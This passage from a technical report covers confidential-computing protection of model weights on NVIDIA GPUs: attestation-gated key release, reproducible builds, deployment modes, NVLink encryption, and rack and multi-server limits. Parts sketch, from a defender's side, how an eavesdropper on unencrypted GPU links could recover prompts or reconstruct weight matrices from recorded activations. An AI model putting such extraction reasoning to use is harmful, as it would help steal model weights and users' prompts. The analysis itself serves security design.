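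The developer also depends on the verifier and on whoever sets the reference values, since either could get any machine approved if compromised. In the container version of NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the software provider and the platform operator register these values, even though the design doesn't trust the operator with the weights. The developer therefore needs the final say over the approved list, because an operator who could add its own image without the developer's consent could obtain the key.

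The key broker is an even more direct target because it can hand out the key itself. In NVIDIA's design for virtual machines, the key management system is on the premises of the customer, who is one of the parties that must not get the weights. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* says the design does not protect against a compromised attestation or key-release administrator. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes how running the broker inside its own confidential virtual machine can reduce this risk.

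Finally, the developer has to trust the serving software. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* requires every component that can read the unencrypted weights to be inside the attested boundary, but such a component can still leak them, through a bug or by design. NVIDIA lists vulnerable inference code among the threats its architecture does not cover.

Developers can limit the damage by restricting how data can leave the virtual machine. NVIDIA's reference image disables remote login and allows outgoing connections only to the attestation service, the key store and approved destinations. Start-up settings also need to be controlled, because a setting could make an otherwise safe program write files somewhere else. Confidential AI's broker withholds the key from the approved program if someone starts it with different arguments.

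### Reproducible builds and published measurements

A matching measurement proves that the machine is running the approved image, but not that the image is safe. An outsider who sees only the hash cannot tell what the software does.

Publishing the source code helps only if people can check that it produces the hash in the attestation report. Ordinary builds make this difficult because two people who compile the same source often get slightly different files. For example, the compiler may insert the date or process files in a different order. A reproducible build removes these differences, so anyone can compile the published source, hash the result and compare it with the reported hash. If the hashes match, the running code was built from the source that auditors have read.

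This is most useful to parties who did not write the software. A developer who builds the image already knows what it intended to put there, but a customer may worry that the image records prompts. A developer that relies on another company's serving software is in the same position as the customer. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that Cohere plans to open-source the full serving stack of Model Vault, its hosting service, so that auditors can confirm it does not log, export or leak data.

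In NVIDIA's threat model, companies can normally agree on signed files, measurements and logging rules without reading each other's code. For deployments that need higher assurance, NVIDIA suggests source review, outside audits or evidence of reproducible builds.

Reproducible builds solve only part of the problem. Auditors can still miss a bug in the code they read, and outsiders cannot rebuild closed firmware. If an attacker changes the source or the build tools before the developer approves the image, the malicious version gets an approved measurement. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore treat the build environment for the protected software as a component of the system that needs its own security.

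### NVIDIA's three deployment modes

NVIDIA offers confidential computing in three forms, which differ mainly in how much software is inside the boundary and who controls it.

| Mode | What the tenant controls | Who remains outside the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential virtual machines | A complete virtual machine | The host's software and administrators |
| Confidential containers | A containerised program | The host's software and administrators |
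| Confidential Bare Metal | The host and its complete software stack | The owner of the infrastructure |

**Confidential virtual machines** follow the protocol above most directly. The model provider ships a whole machine image, including the operating system, and the operator launches it but cannot look inside. The model provider is responsible for making the image secure. NVIDIA and Fortanix validated this arrangement on servers with eight RTX PRO 6000 GPUs, which have about 760 GiB of memory in total. That is enough to hold a trillion weights at 4 bits each, but not at 8 bits.

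**Confidential containers** suit companies that use Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many servers. Kubernetes groups containers, which are packaged programs, into units called pods. Ordinary pods on a server share the host's kernel, the core of its operating system, so whoever controls the host can access their contents. NVIDIA's version uses the open-source software Kata Containers to run each pod in its own confidential virtual machine. The container edition of NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* dates the first general release of this architecture to May 2026.

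Kubernetes complicates attestation because its control plane, the software that decides what runs where, is outside the trust boundary. A hostile operator could use it to start the wrong program or change a program's settings. NVIDIA's container protocol therefore requires evidence about the container image and the rules for running it, as well as about the CPU, GPU and virtual machine.

Confidential AI had a related problem with a different design, which runs a whole Kubernetes node inside one confidential virtual machine. The CPU measures the node when it starts, before anyone knows which containers will run there, so two pods on the same node have the same attestation. A broker that relied on it alone could give one pod's key to the other. The company had to add a separate proof of identity for each workload. Giving every pod its own virtual machine also avoids the shared attestation,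 but each virtual machine then needs GPUs assigned to it.

**Confidential Bare Metal**, the newest mode, runs the tenant's operating system directly on the server, with no hypervisor from the cloud company underneath it. NVIDIA introduced it on 21 October 2026 for developers of frontier models who rent dedicated servers from cloud companies or use servers on other companies' premises, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026).

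The other two modes use TDX or SEV-SNP to isolate a virtual machine from a hostile host. On bare metal, the tenant has exclusive control of the server, and this control replaces the CPU-side isolation as the main defence. In its overview of the modes, NVIDIA states that the tenant's host software and administrators "remain trusted", while the infrastructure owner stays outside the trust boundary.

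Exclusive control is not enough, because the infrastructure owner had the server first and still has physical access to it. Sina reports that the new mode combines hardware isolation, cryptographic attestation and access control, and protects models in memory and during execution. Neither Sina nor NVIDIA's overview explains which CPU features provide this protection. To detect changes to the firmware or operating system, the tenant would presumably need a measured boot, in which the server records a hash of each piece of software as it starts. The tenant would also need encrypted CPU memory to guard against anyone removing or probing the memory modules.

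Bare metal gives the developer more freedom but puts more software in the trusted computing base. An intruder who gains administrator access to the tenant's operating system could read the weights in CPU memory, which even the host's administrator could not do in the other modes. Bare metal therefore suits an AI company that distrusts its cloud provider. It offers less protection against the company's own insiders, and it would not hide the weights from a customer who administered the server.

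Cohere plans to use Confidential Bare Metal in Model Vault, and promises that its own staff cannot read customers' prompts in that service. NVIDIA's design treats the tenant's administrators as trusted, so if Cohere is the tenant, it will need additional controls to keep that promise.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

Key-release policies are usually specific to one product. In September 2026, OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), an open standard that would let developers express the conditions for releasing a key in a common form. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes WCM as a developer preview. The standard comes with a Python software kit and a public test suite.

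The developer signs a set of conditions that a machine must meet, and the weights stay encrypted until the machine proves that it meets them. OPAQUE's Imran Siddique contrasts this with existing services that protect customers' data, saying, "WCM protects the model from the customer." The exchange resembles NVIDIA's. A program in the TEE requests a single-use challenge, and the attestation ties the challenge, a measurement of the program and a transport key to that launch. The broker then encrypts the weights' key so that only that program can decrypt it, even if someone intercepts the reply.

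The developer can also withdraw access if the conditions change. Withdrawal can stop a broker from releasing the key again, but it cannot by itself erase weights that a running machine has already decrypted. To erase those, the software inside the TEE would have to check regularly whether it still has permission and shut down if it does not.

OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers. It also reports that two independent builds of the software kit gave identical output across 5,948 files, as reproducible builds should. These tests are encouraging for one GPU, but they do not show that the standard works for a model spread over many GPUs.

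The public demonstration uses no confidential hardware. It runs the broker and the protected program in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. The test suite's 91 checks also use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of GPUs. Passing them confirms that the protocol's logic works as written, but a developer still has to test the machine that will hold the weights.

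Even on real hardware, the broker relies on the secrecy of the chips' signing keys. An attacker who has extracted one can forge a report with a valid signature, which the broker cannot distinguish from a real report. Pogorelec notes that OPAQUE refers to published research on physical attacks and does not claim to have solved this problem.

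## Encrypting the links between GPUs in one server

Once the broker has released the key, the driver spreads the weights of a large model over several GPUs. Those GPUs exchange data for every token the model processes or generates. Within one server, this data travels over NVLink without passing through the CPU, so the encryption on the PCIe link does not protect it.

### What crosses the links

Tensor parallelism splits every layer of the model across the GPUs. A layer multiplies a list of numbers representing a token by large matrices of weights, and each GPU holds a slice of each matrix. One slice gives only a partial result, so the GPUs perform an all-reduce, which adds up the partial results and gives every GPU the total. A standard layer needs two all-reduces, one after the attention step, which combines information from different tokens, and one after the feed-forward step, which processes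 each token separately. The intermediate results that the GPUs exchange are called activations.

Expert parallelism suits mixture-of-experts models, whose feed-forward step consists of many smaller networks called experts. A router picks a few experts for each token. The experts are on different GPUs, so the server sends the token's activations to the GPUs that hold the chosen experts and then collects the results.

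Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU a run of consecutive layers. A GPU passes activations to the next one only after it has run the token through all of its layers.

Data parallelism gives each GPU, or each group of GPUs, a complete copy of the model and a share of the requests. The copies don't exchange data during inference. In training they have to stay identical, so after every batch the GPUs average their gradients, the corrections to the weights computed for each copy from its own examples.

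Operators often combine these methods. Asad and Grunseid, for instance, ran a 397-billion-parameter model on eight B200s with data parallelism for the attention step and expert parallelism for the experts.

The weights mostly stay where the driver loaded them. But they cross the links in sharded training, a common form of data parallelism in which each GPU stores a fraction of the weights and fetches the rest from the others just before it needs them. Some inference servers also move experts between GPUs when one GPU is getting too many tokens.

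### What an eavesdropper could learn

Sharded training would be the easiest target because every weight crosses the links on each pass through the model. A recording of one GPU's traffic during a single pass would therefore contain the whole model.

Ordinary data-parallel training sends gradients instead. In its simplest form, each training step changes the weights w by subtracting the averaged gradient g, multiplied by a learning rate η:

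w_new = w_old − η g

An eavesdropper who knew the starting weights could reconstruct the finished model by applying the recorded gradients in order. The starting weights are public whenever a company fine-tunes an open model. Real training uses more complicated update rules, but these also compute each update from the gradients and a few settings that an attacker might guess.

Tensor parallelism exposes activations from every layer, which can reveal the user's prompt. In a standard language model, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. An attacker with a copy of the model could therefore try tokens at the first position until the activations match, then move on to the next position. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, this takes at most 128,000 trials per position.

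If the weights are secret, the activations could help someone reconstruct them. The last layer of a model multiplies a vector h by a matrix W to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. An eavesdropper can reconstruct h by adding up the recorded results of earlier layers. If the GPUs also split the last layer between them, the scores cross the link too. When h has 8,192 entries, 8,192 independent examples are enough to solve for the matrix:

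W = Z H⁻¹

The columns of H are the recorded vectors, and the columns of Z are the matching scores. A busy server generates that many tokens within seconds, but rounding errors mean the attacker would want more examples.

Other layers contain steps that rule out such a direct solution. An attacker could still train a substitute for each layer on its recorded inputs and outputs, which is a much smaller problem than imitating the whole model from its answers. These conclusions are deduced from how the layers work, not drawn from a reported attack.

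Expert parallelism exposes the inputs and outputs of individual experts, which would make each expert easier to imitate. In pipeline parallelism, an eavesdropper sees only the activations passed from one GPU to the next. Those may still be enough to recover a prompt, but if 80 layers are split evenly across eight GPUs, the eavesdropper would have to imitate ten layers at a time.

An attacker who could insert messages on an unauthenticated link might use NVLink's direct memory access to request the weights. The links therefore need authentication as well as secrecy.

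### How much data an all-reduce moves

Meta's Llama-3-70B has 80 layers, and each token's activations are a list of 8,192 numbers, which takes up 16,384 bytes at 2 bytes per number. With two all-reduces per layer, or 160 per token, the GPUs have to add up about 2.6 MB of activations for every token.

Each GPU sends more than that. In a common method, the ring all-reduce, every GPU passes data only to its neighbour in a circle. With eight GPUs, each divides its list into eight pieces. The pieces travel around the ring for seven steps, and each GPU adds its own numbers to a piece before passing it on. Every GPU then holds one finished piece, and another seven steps distribute the finished pieces to all. In general, for n GPUs and a list of size S, each GPU sends:

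2 × (n − 1)/n × S

With eight GPUs, each GPU sends 1.75 times S, or about 4.6 MB per token. For a prompt of 8,192 tokens, which the server processes together, each GPU sends about 38 GB.

NVIDIA's *MNNVL User Guide* describes a 72-GPU rack with nine switch trays, each of which appears to carry 57.6 terabits per second in each direction simultaneously, or 900 GB/s each way per GPU. Eight-GPU B200 servers use the same generation of NVLink. Transferring the 38 GB at this speed takes at least 42 milliseconds, and the GPUs may have little other work during that time.

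Expert parallelism can reduce this traffic. If the same model's feed-forward steps consisted of experts spread evenly over the eight GPUs, and each token went to k of them, each GPU would send about k/8 as much data for these steps as it would with all-reduces. There would be no reduction if k were 8, but data parallelism for the attention steps would still remove the other half of the all-reduces. With pipeline parallelism, each GPU sends 16 KB per token, about 280 times less than in the ring.

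When the model writes its answer, it produces one token at a time for each conversation. For a single conversation, the delay on each message then matters far more than the bandwidth, because the 4.6 MB consists of 2,240 successive messages of 2 KB each and would take only 5 microseconds to send at full speed. For such small all-reduces, servers often avoid the ring and have each GPU send its whole list to the seven others at once, which moves four times as much data but takes one step instead of 14.

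### Why encryption at this speed is hard

The CPU could not encrypt NVLink traffic fast enough. Asad and Grunseid found that one core of their server's CPU could encrypt at most about 13.9 GB/s with AES-256-GCM. At that rate, encrypting what one GPU can send over NVLink would take 65 cores. Eight GPUs would need about 520 cores for encryption and the same number again for decryption.

The cipher circuits therefore have to be in the GPU. AES works on blocks of 16 bytes, so 900 GB/s means 56 billion blocks per second in each direction. A circuit that finishes one block per clock cycle at 2 GHz handles 32 GB/s. Each GPU would need at least 29 such circuits for each direction, plus more to compute the authentication tags. A reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* confirms that Blackwell's NVLink has its own cryptographic hardware,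 which works "at (near) line speeds".

The sender must also never use the same initialization vector (IV) twice with one key. If each packet held 256 bytes, a GPU would send 3.5 billion packets per second. At that rate, a 32-bit IV counter would run out after 1.2 seconds, while a 64-bit counter would last about 166 years. A B200 has 18 parallel NVLink connections, so packets can arrive out of order. Either each connection must keep its own count, or every packet must carry its number, which uses bandwidth.

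The GPUs need keys for one another as well as for the driver. Eight GPUs form 28 pairs, which need 28 keys, or 56 if each direction has its own. One shared key would be simpler to distribute, but the eight senders would have to divide up the IVs so that no two used the same one. With a shared key, a flaw in a single GPU would also expose the traffic of all eight.

Nertney and Mandakolathur do not describe how Blackwell GPUs agree on their NVLink keys. The driver could coordinate the keys, since it already has an encrypted session with every GPU in the virtual machine. Nertney and Mandakolathur name 256-bit AES-GCM as the cipher for data entering and leaving the GPU in general, but do not specify the format used on NVLink.

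Authentication tags use bandwidth too. A full AES-GCM tag is 16 bytes, which adds 6% to a 256-byte packet. Larger packets would lower this share but increase delay, because the receiver shouldn't use any of the data until it has received the whole packet and checked its tag. On the B200, Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of about 10% in collective operations and roughly four times the usual delay on small writes between GPUs.

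### Switches that copy and add data

NVIDIA's switches support multicast, in which a GPU sends data once and the switch copies it to all the others. They also support in-switch reduction, in which the switch adds up the GPUs' partial results and returns the total. Ideally, each GPU then sends its list once and receives the answer once, instead of sending 1.75 times as much in a ring. For the prompt of 8,192 tokens, this would cut the traffic per GPU from 38 GB to about 21 GB, and the minimum time from 42 to 24 milliseconds.

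Encryption between GPUs interferes with both functions. A switch can copy ciphertext, but if each pair of GPUs has its own key, only one of the recipients can decrypt the copies. A key shared by the whole group would let every recipient decrypt them.

Addition is harder because AES-GCM encrypts with XOR. Two GPUs' partial results P₁ and P₂ reach the switch as P₁ ⊕ K₁ and P₂ ⊕ K₂, where K₁ and K₂ are streams of bits generated by the cipher. Adding these as numbers does not give an encrypted version of P₁ + P₂, because XOR flips individual bits while addition carries from one bit to the next. The authentication tags would no longer match either.

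Some ciphers allow encrypted numbers to be added. If each GPU hid its number by adding a secret value instead of using XOR, the switch could add the hidden numbers and the receivers could subtract the total of the secrets. This works for whole numbers, but language models mostly use floating-point numbers, which are rounded after each addition. The GPUs would also still need a new way to detect tampering.

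The other solution is to give the switch the keys, so that it can decrypt the incoming data, add it up and encrypt the result. The switch would then hold plaintext activations from every GPU, which would make it part of the trusted computing base. Customers would have to attest its firmware, and it would need cipher circuits on all its ports.

Asad and Grunseid report that Blackwell's CC mode blocks multicast over NVSwitch. CUDA programs use the same multicast calls to set up in-switch reduction, so that is unavailable too. A kernel in the FlashInfer library that combines an all-reduce with the normalisation step after it has to use a version without multicast. Asad and Grunseid's serving software did its all-reduces with a custom routine that works the same way with CC mode on or off, so most of its communication code didn't have to change.

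Encryption cannot be the whole reason for the restriction, because NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes also list the multicast calls as unsupported in Protected PCIe, the Hopper mode for eight GPUs, where the links carry plaintext. The notes don't explain why, but one possible reason is that a multicast write reaches the memory of several GPUs at once, which would complicate the firewall around each GPU's protected region.

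Speed comparisons may not fully reflect the loss. When NVIDIA compared a B300 server with CC mode on and off, it ran the unprotected baseline without the symmetric-memory option of SGLang, a program for serving language models. That option enables faster all-reduce routines, some of which use multicast. An operator who normally turns it on could lose more speed than NVIDIA measured.

### Protected PCIe on Hopper servers

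The first confidential GPUs could not work together. The H100's first general-availability release notes (NVIDIA, 2024) allow only one GPU per virtual machine and warn that assigning several produces "undefined behavior". A server could hold eight H100s, but each had to run its own model, and no protected model could be larger than the memory of one chip. The notes are from February 2024, about two months before the release date that McDowell gave.

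Protected PCIe removed this limit in 2025. *Deployment Guide for Confidential Computing* (Nertney, 2026) dates its first multi-GPU instructions to 25 February 2025. By the end of April, NVIDIA had announced general availability for servers with eight H100s or H200s, using CUDA 12.8 and the R570 driver. The hypervisor assigns all eight GPUs and the server's four NVSwitches to one confidential virtual machine. The driver encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs as in single-GPU mode, and the customer attests the GPUs and the switches.

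The GPUs do not encrypt the data they send each other. NVIDIA announced that it removed NVLink encryption to improve performance, which implies that an earlier design included it. The company has been open about the compromise. A reply in the forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* confirms that a physical attack could expose NVLink data and calls the mode "an explicit tradeoff between performance and security".

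The reply also gives reasons such an attack would be difficult. NVLink is proprietary, so an attacker may struggle to buy an analyser that can decode it, whereas PCIe analysers are common. The attacker would probably have to modify the circuit board to attach one. Doing so could disturb the signal enough to slow the server or corrupt data, and the user might notice.

These obstacles protect against a technician with ordinary tools and little time. They protect less well against a customer who owns the server but must not get the weights, because that customer can take a spare server apart, practise on it and blame any errors on a faulty board. The reply says only that it "may be difficult" to get an analyser and that the board will "probably" need modification.

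Protected PCIe relies on exclusive use to prevent software attacks. No other customer has a GPU on the same links, and the switches belong to the protected virtual machine, so the host's operating system has no ordinary way to read the traffic on them. Exclusive use also makes the mode inflexible. NVIDIA's release notes restrict it to air-cooled servers with exactly eight GPUs and four switches, so a customer whose model needs only two H100s still has to take the whole server.

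Protected PCIe also restricts what software can do. The only communication library NVIDIA supports in this mode is its own NCCL, which handles collective operations. Programs cannot use CUDA's interprocess communication, which lets separate programs share GPU memory, and GPUs cannot send data directly to one another over PCIe.

### Encrypted NVLink on Blackwell servers

Blackwell's multi-GPU mode encrypts NVLink traffic between up to eight GPUs in one confidential virtual machine. NVIDIA described the mode before customers could use it. Nertney and Mandakolathur presented it in a white paper on 14 August 2025, but in release notes from the same month, NVIDIA made confidential computing on the B200 generally available only for one GPU per virtual machine, a limit it called temporary. A user in the forum thread about Blackwell's encryption had already assigned eight GPUs to a confidential virtual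 machine and found that NVLink did not appear.

The missing software arrived over the following months. On 9 October 2025, NVIDIA's *Releases* page for its attestation tools listed support for Blackwell's multi-GPU mode, with the driver still to come. The forum user later confirmed that eight B200s were working with driver 590 and "full NVLink encryption". Nertney added Blackwell to the deployment guide on 7 January 2026, and the April edition lists the B200 as supported in single-GPU and multi-GPU modes.

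NVIDIA's *Platform Support* page describes an early-access version of confidential containers that allowed only one GPU at a time. The first general release, in May 2026, supported several B200s, and version 1.1.0 added the B300. Attestation services have since added support for multiple GPUs, and Intel (2026) lists both single-GPU and multi-GPU attestation for the H100 and the B200.

| Mode | GPUs in one virtual machine | NVLink traffic | Availability |
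|---|---|---|---|
| Single-GPU CC, Hopper | One H100 | None | Early access July 2023, general release February 2024 |
| Protected PCIe, Hopper | Eight H100s or H200s | Unencrypted | General release by the end of April 2025 |
| Single-GPU CC, Blackwell | One B200 | None | General release August 2025 |
| Multi-GPU CC, Blackwell | Up to eight B200s | Encrypted | In the deployment guide by April 2026, in the general release for containers May 2026 |
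| Multi-GPU CC, Blackwell | Up to eight B300s | Encrypted | Supported in 2026 |

Asad and Grunseid ran several models and training jobs on eight B200s with the mode on, which is the best outside evidence that it works. They measured a drop in NVLink bandwidth, as one would expect from encryption. But they did not check the encryption itself, so the claim that only ciphertext travels over the links is still supported only by NVIDIA's own statements.

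Blackwell also changes who manages the switches. A program called Fabric Manager has to configure them before the GPUs can communicate. Nertney's guide describes installing it on the untrusted host, but operators can also run it in a separate maintenance virtual machine or in the customer's virtual machine. In Protected PCIe, where the switches carry plaintext, the switches belong to the customer's protected virtual machine instead.

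Encryption makes the Blackwell arrangement reasonable, because a host that controls the switches sees only ciphertext. This holds only if each GPU verifies that it is exchanging keys with another attested GPU. Otherwise, the host could route the traffic to a GPU it controls, which could then take part in the key exchange. The driver could confirm the GPUs' identities through its own sessions with them, but NVIDIA's guide and white paper do not state whether it does.

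NVIDIA's container software does not let an operator protect a group of fewer than eight GPUs, such as four B200s for a model that needs no more, although the white paper's phrase "up to eight" suggests that this is possible. At 4 bits per weight, the three-trillion-weight model that was slightly too large for eight B200s fits on eight B300s, which have about 2.1 TB of memory in total. At 8 bits, it would need more GPUs than either server has.

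## Extending protection to full racks and to clusters of servers

The largest protected group that NVIDIA documents in detail, and that outside engineers have measured, is eight GPUs in one server. In January 2026, NVIDIA announced the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack that is supposed to hold 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs inside one protected boundary. Customers can now rent the rack, but it is less certain that they can run all 72 GPUs with the protection on. To use more than one rack, a developer has to connect separately protected machines over a network.

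Some models need the larger boundary. A Rubin GPU has up to 288 GB of HBM, according to NVIDIA, so eight of them hold about 2.3 TB. A model with three trillion 8-bit weights takes up 3 TB, so it needs at least 11 GPUs. The full rack has about 20.7 TB, enough for three copies of that model at 16 bits per weight.

### What the Vera Rubin rack encrypts

NVIDIA builds the rack from trays. Each compute tray has two Vera CPUs and four Rubin GPUs, so 72 GPUs take 18 trays. Separate switch trays connect every GPU to every other over NVLink 6, the newest generation of the link. NVIDIA calls the whole rack a "fully encrypted, unified trusted execution environment" and lists four protections:

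- NVLink encryption for traffic between GPUs
- encryption on NVLink-C2C, the short link that joins a CPU to its GPUs and to other CPUs
- IDE encryption on PCIe connections
- TDISP, which lets a TEE check and admit a device

Together these would encrypt every link between processors in the rack. The list doesn't cover the connections between each processor and its own memory, so it leaves open whether Rubin encrypts its HBM. Vera's memory is on removable modules. Intel and AMD encrypt such memory in their confidential virtual machines, and Vera probably does the same, but NVIDIA doesn't say so in its description of the platform.

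On an eight-GPU server, the TEE is a single virtual machine. A rack can't work that way because each compute tray is a separate computer with its own operating system. The "unified" rack-wide TEE must therefore be a group of protected environments that have verified one another and agreed on keys. NVIDIA has described the result but does not explain in its technical overview how the trays do this.

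### What had to change in the hardware

The CPU was the main obstacle to protecting a full rack. The previous rack, the Grace Blackwell NVL72, uses NVIDIA's Grace CPU, and NVIDIA's comparison of Grace with its successor, Vera, lists confidential computing as "NA" for Grace and "Supported" for Vera. Without a protected CPU, the host's administrator could read the driver's memory, copy the keys for its encrypted session with the GPU, and decrypt the weights on their way to the GPU. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* reports that NVIDIA credited Vera's confidential computing feature in a briefing with making the "first rack-scale Trusted Execution Environment" possible.

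The Vera rack also uses a different link between each CPU and its GPUs, called NVLink-C2C. It carries 1.8 TB/s, counting both directions, and lets programs treat CPU and GPU memory as one pool, so a GPU can read part of a long conversation's KV cache directly from CPU memory. Bounce buffers could not support these direct reads, because the driver would have to encrypt and copy the data before each one. The rack therefore needs hardware that encrypts the link and lets an approved GPU access the CPU's private memory.

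NVLink 6 doubles the bandwidth between GPUs to 1.8 TB/s in each direction per GPU. If one AES circuit handles 32 GB/s, as in the earlier estimate for Blackwell, each GPU now needs 57 circuits per direction. Key management grows even faster, because 72 GPUs form 2,556 pairs, compared with 28 on an eight-GPU server.

NVIDIA says that NVLink 6 switches can add up the GPUs' partial results, which reduces all-reduce traffic by up to 50% and the time for tensor-parallel work by up to 20%. This function is unavailable in Blackwell's confidential computing mode. NVIDIA advertises both encryption and in-switch addition for the Vera rack but doesn't say whether they work at the same time.

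If they do, the switches probably handle plaintext and belong to the trusted computing base. Each switch tray contains four switch chips, so a rack with nine switch trays, as in the Blackwell generation, would have 36 of them. The signed attestation that NVIDIA introduced for the NVLink 6 switch chip would then be essential. If the switches only forward ciphertext, attestation is still useful, but a compromised switch could do little more than drop or delay messages.

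### Attesting a rack that changes while it runs

NVIDIA says customers can verify the rack's CPUs, GPUs, network cards, firmware, drivers and running workload against reference measurements. They can do this through NVIDIA's online service, with stored results or without an internet connection.

The rack is harder to verify than a single server because its maintenance features allow it to change after it has passed its check. To keep a service available, technicians can replace a switch tray while the rack is running, and the remaining switches take over its traffic. Operators can also update the switch software without stopping jobs. After either change, as after a GPU replacement, a stored result would no longer describe the rack, and the verifier would have to check the new tray or software.

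Many organisations already struggle with attestation at smaller scales. VentureBeat reports that 84% of respondents to a survey by the Confidential Computing Consortium and the research firm IDC had difficulties validating attestation.

### What customers can use in December 2026

*CoreWeave brings Nvidia Vera Rubin, AI tools to its cloud services* (Patrizio, 2026) reported on 1 October that the cloud company CoreWeave offered the Vera Rubin rack. Later that month, *Google Cloud и NVIDIA запустят в ноябре инстансы на базе Vera Rubin* (ServerNews, 2026) reported that Google planned to make it generally available in Europe in November.

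These launches show that customers can rent the hardware, but not that they can turn on confidential computing for a whole rack. NVIDIA lists Rubin among the platforms that support confidential computing and advertises one security domain for all 72 GPUs, but refers customers to a separate list for the exact configurations. The software for confidential containers seems to lag behind the hardware. In November 2026, NVIDIA still named only AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX as the CPU protections for its containers, and Vera, an Arm processor, can use neither.

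NVIDIA also extended confidential computing to older and smaller systems on 21 October 2026, the day it introduced Confidential Bare Metal. Sina names the Grace Blackwell NVL72, the HGX Rubin NVL8 with x86 processors, and the DGX Rubin NVL8. The two NVL8 systems each have eight Rubin GPUs. An x86 server can use TDX or SEV-SNP, so the existing design of one confidential virtual machine with eight GPUs should need few changes.

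The Grace Blackwell rack's support for confidential computing is harder to explain, because its CPU lacks the feature. The rack probably relies on Confidential Bare Metal, a mode NVIDIA offers to tenants who control the host, so the CPU doesn't have to protect a virtual machine from the host. But Grace may lack the memory encryption this mode would need to protect against physical probing.

Neither Sina's report nor NVIDIA's overview makes clear whether the extension puts all 72 GPUs inside one boundary. A tenant who rents the whole rack controls all 18 trays, which would make a 72-GPU boundary possible. But NVIDIA describes encrypted NVLink for Blackwell servers only across "up to 8" GPUs, and each tray of the Grace Blackwell rack has four.

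The answer affects speed as well as security. GPUs in different trays share memory by exchanging handles, references that let one program open another's memory. NVIDIA states in its operations guide for earlier systems that programs cannot pass these handles outside the trusted boundary. If the same rule applied here and each tray were its own boundary, the rack would lose the direct memory access between trays that makes it useful for large models. Developers should therefore treat 72-GPU protection on Grace Blackwell as unconfirmed until NVIDIA or a cloud company specifies it.

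A developer who needs this protection now should ask the cloud company for an exact, tested configuration. NVIDIA's *Hardware (Host) and Platform Software Requirements* warns that support is limited to specific combinations of server, CPU, GPU count, firmware and mode, and changes quickly. Google, for example, is extending its support to A4X Max, a service built on the newer GB300 racks. Sina's report of that plan doesn't give how many GPUs one customer can protect together.

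### The slow path between protected servers

Large services and training runs use many servers. GPUs in different servers normally exchange data through GPUDirect RDMA, which lets the network cards read and write GPU memory directly.

CC mode on Blackwell blocks this route. The GPU's firewall treats the network card as an outside device, and rightly so, because a card that could read protected memory could also send the weights to anyone. Asad and Grunseid explain that the data has to go from GPU to CPU, across to the other CPU, and then to the other GPU. With software encryption on the network, a block of data takes this route:

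1. A copy engine on the first GPU encrypts the block and writes it to a bounce buffer.
2. The driver decrypts it inside the first confidential virtual machine.
3. Software in that virtual machine encrypts it again, with a key it shares with the second server, and passes it to the network card.
4. The second virtual machine receives the block and decrypts it.
5. The second driver encrypts it for its own GPU, where a copy engine decrypts it.

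The block goes through three rounds of encryption and decryption. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 GB/s between a protected B200 and its CPU. Only about one CPU core at a time handles each GPU's encryption, and adding threads didn't help. NVIDIA lists 100 GB/s (800 gigabits per second) of network bandwidth per GPU for Grace Blackwell racks.

The table below shows the estimated effect of this tenfold difference for a model with the dimensions of Llama-3-70B on eight-GPU servers. The estimates assume that the eight GPUs share the work equally and include only the time to send the data.

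| Task | Data sent per GPU | Through the CPUs at 10 GB/s | Direct at 100 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the KV cache of an 8,192-token prompt | 0.34 GB | 34 ms | 3.4 ms |
| Move the KV cache of a 131,072-token prompt | 5.4 GB | 540 ms | 54 ms |
| Pass an 8,192-token prompt to the next server in a pipeline | 0.017 GB | 1.7 ms | 0.2 ms |
| Process that prompt with tensor parallelism over two servers | 2.7 GB | 270 ms | 27 ms |
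| Send each token of that prompt to eight experts per layer, all on other servers | 10.7 GB | 1.1 s | 110 ms |
| Average the gradients of one training step over many servers | 35 GB | 3.5 s | 350 ms |

These figures are calculated from bandwidth, and real systems would be slower. In a separate test, Asad and Grunseid recorded only 3.5 GB/s from the CPU to the GPU, which would nearly triple the times in the third column.

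### Serving that splits prompts from answers

A language model first processes the whole prompt, which keeps the GPU's arithmetic units busy. It then generates the answer one token at a time, at a speed that depends mostly on how fast the GPU can read its memory. Many large services run these two phases on separate groups of GPUs, an arrangement called prefill/decode disaggregation, so that one user's long prompt doesn't delay everyone else's answers. After the first group has processed a prompt, it has to send the KV cache to the second.

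In Llama-3-70B, each token adds about 0.33 MB to the cache. Eight GPUs sending at 10 GB/s each could therefore move the cache for about 244,000 prompt tokens per second, which is probably more than they could process. Delay is the bigger problem, because a user with a 131,072-token prompt would wait about half a second longer for the second word of the answer. The extra wait would be about a second if the receiving server started work only after the whole cache had reached its CPU. The software can hide much of this delay by sending each layer's cache while the GPUs compute the next layer.

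Asad and Grunseid call disaggregation under CC mode "a harder integration problem" but did not measure it. Existing transfer software generally relies on RDMA and pinned memory, which is CPU memory that the operating system will not move. Protected virtual machines on their system provided neither. An operator can avoid the transfer by running both phases on the same server, but loses the efficiency gained by splitting them.

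### Models spread over several servers

The slow path's effect on a large model's speed depends on how the developer divides the model. Pipeline parallelism slows down the least, because each server sends a token's activations over the network only once. For a prompt of 8,192 tokens, this transfer takes less than 2 milliseconds. A developer whose model is too large for eight Blackwell GPUs could therefore use current hardware to run half of its layers on one protected server and half on another.

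With tensor parallelism, each of Llama-3-70B's 160 all-reduces per token would have to go through the CPUs, which adds a fixed delay even when the message is tiny. Asad and Grunseid measured 3 to 6 microseconds to set up the encryption of a small transfer, and about 12 extra microseconds each time the CPU submits work to the GPU. If every all-reduce incurred these delays once on each server, one after the other, they would add about 5 milliseconds per token.

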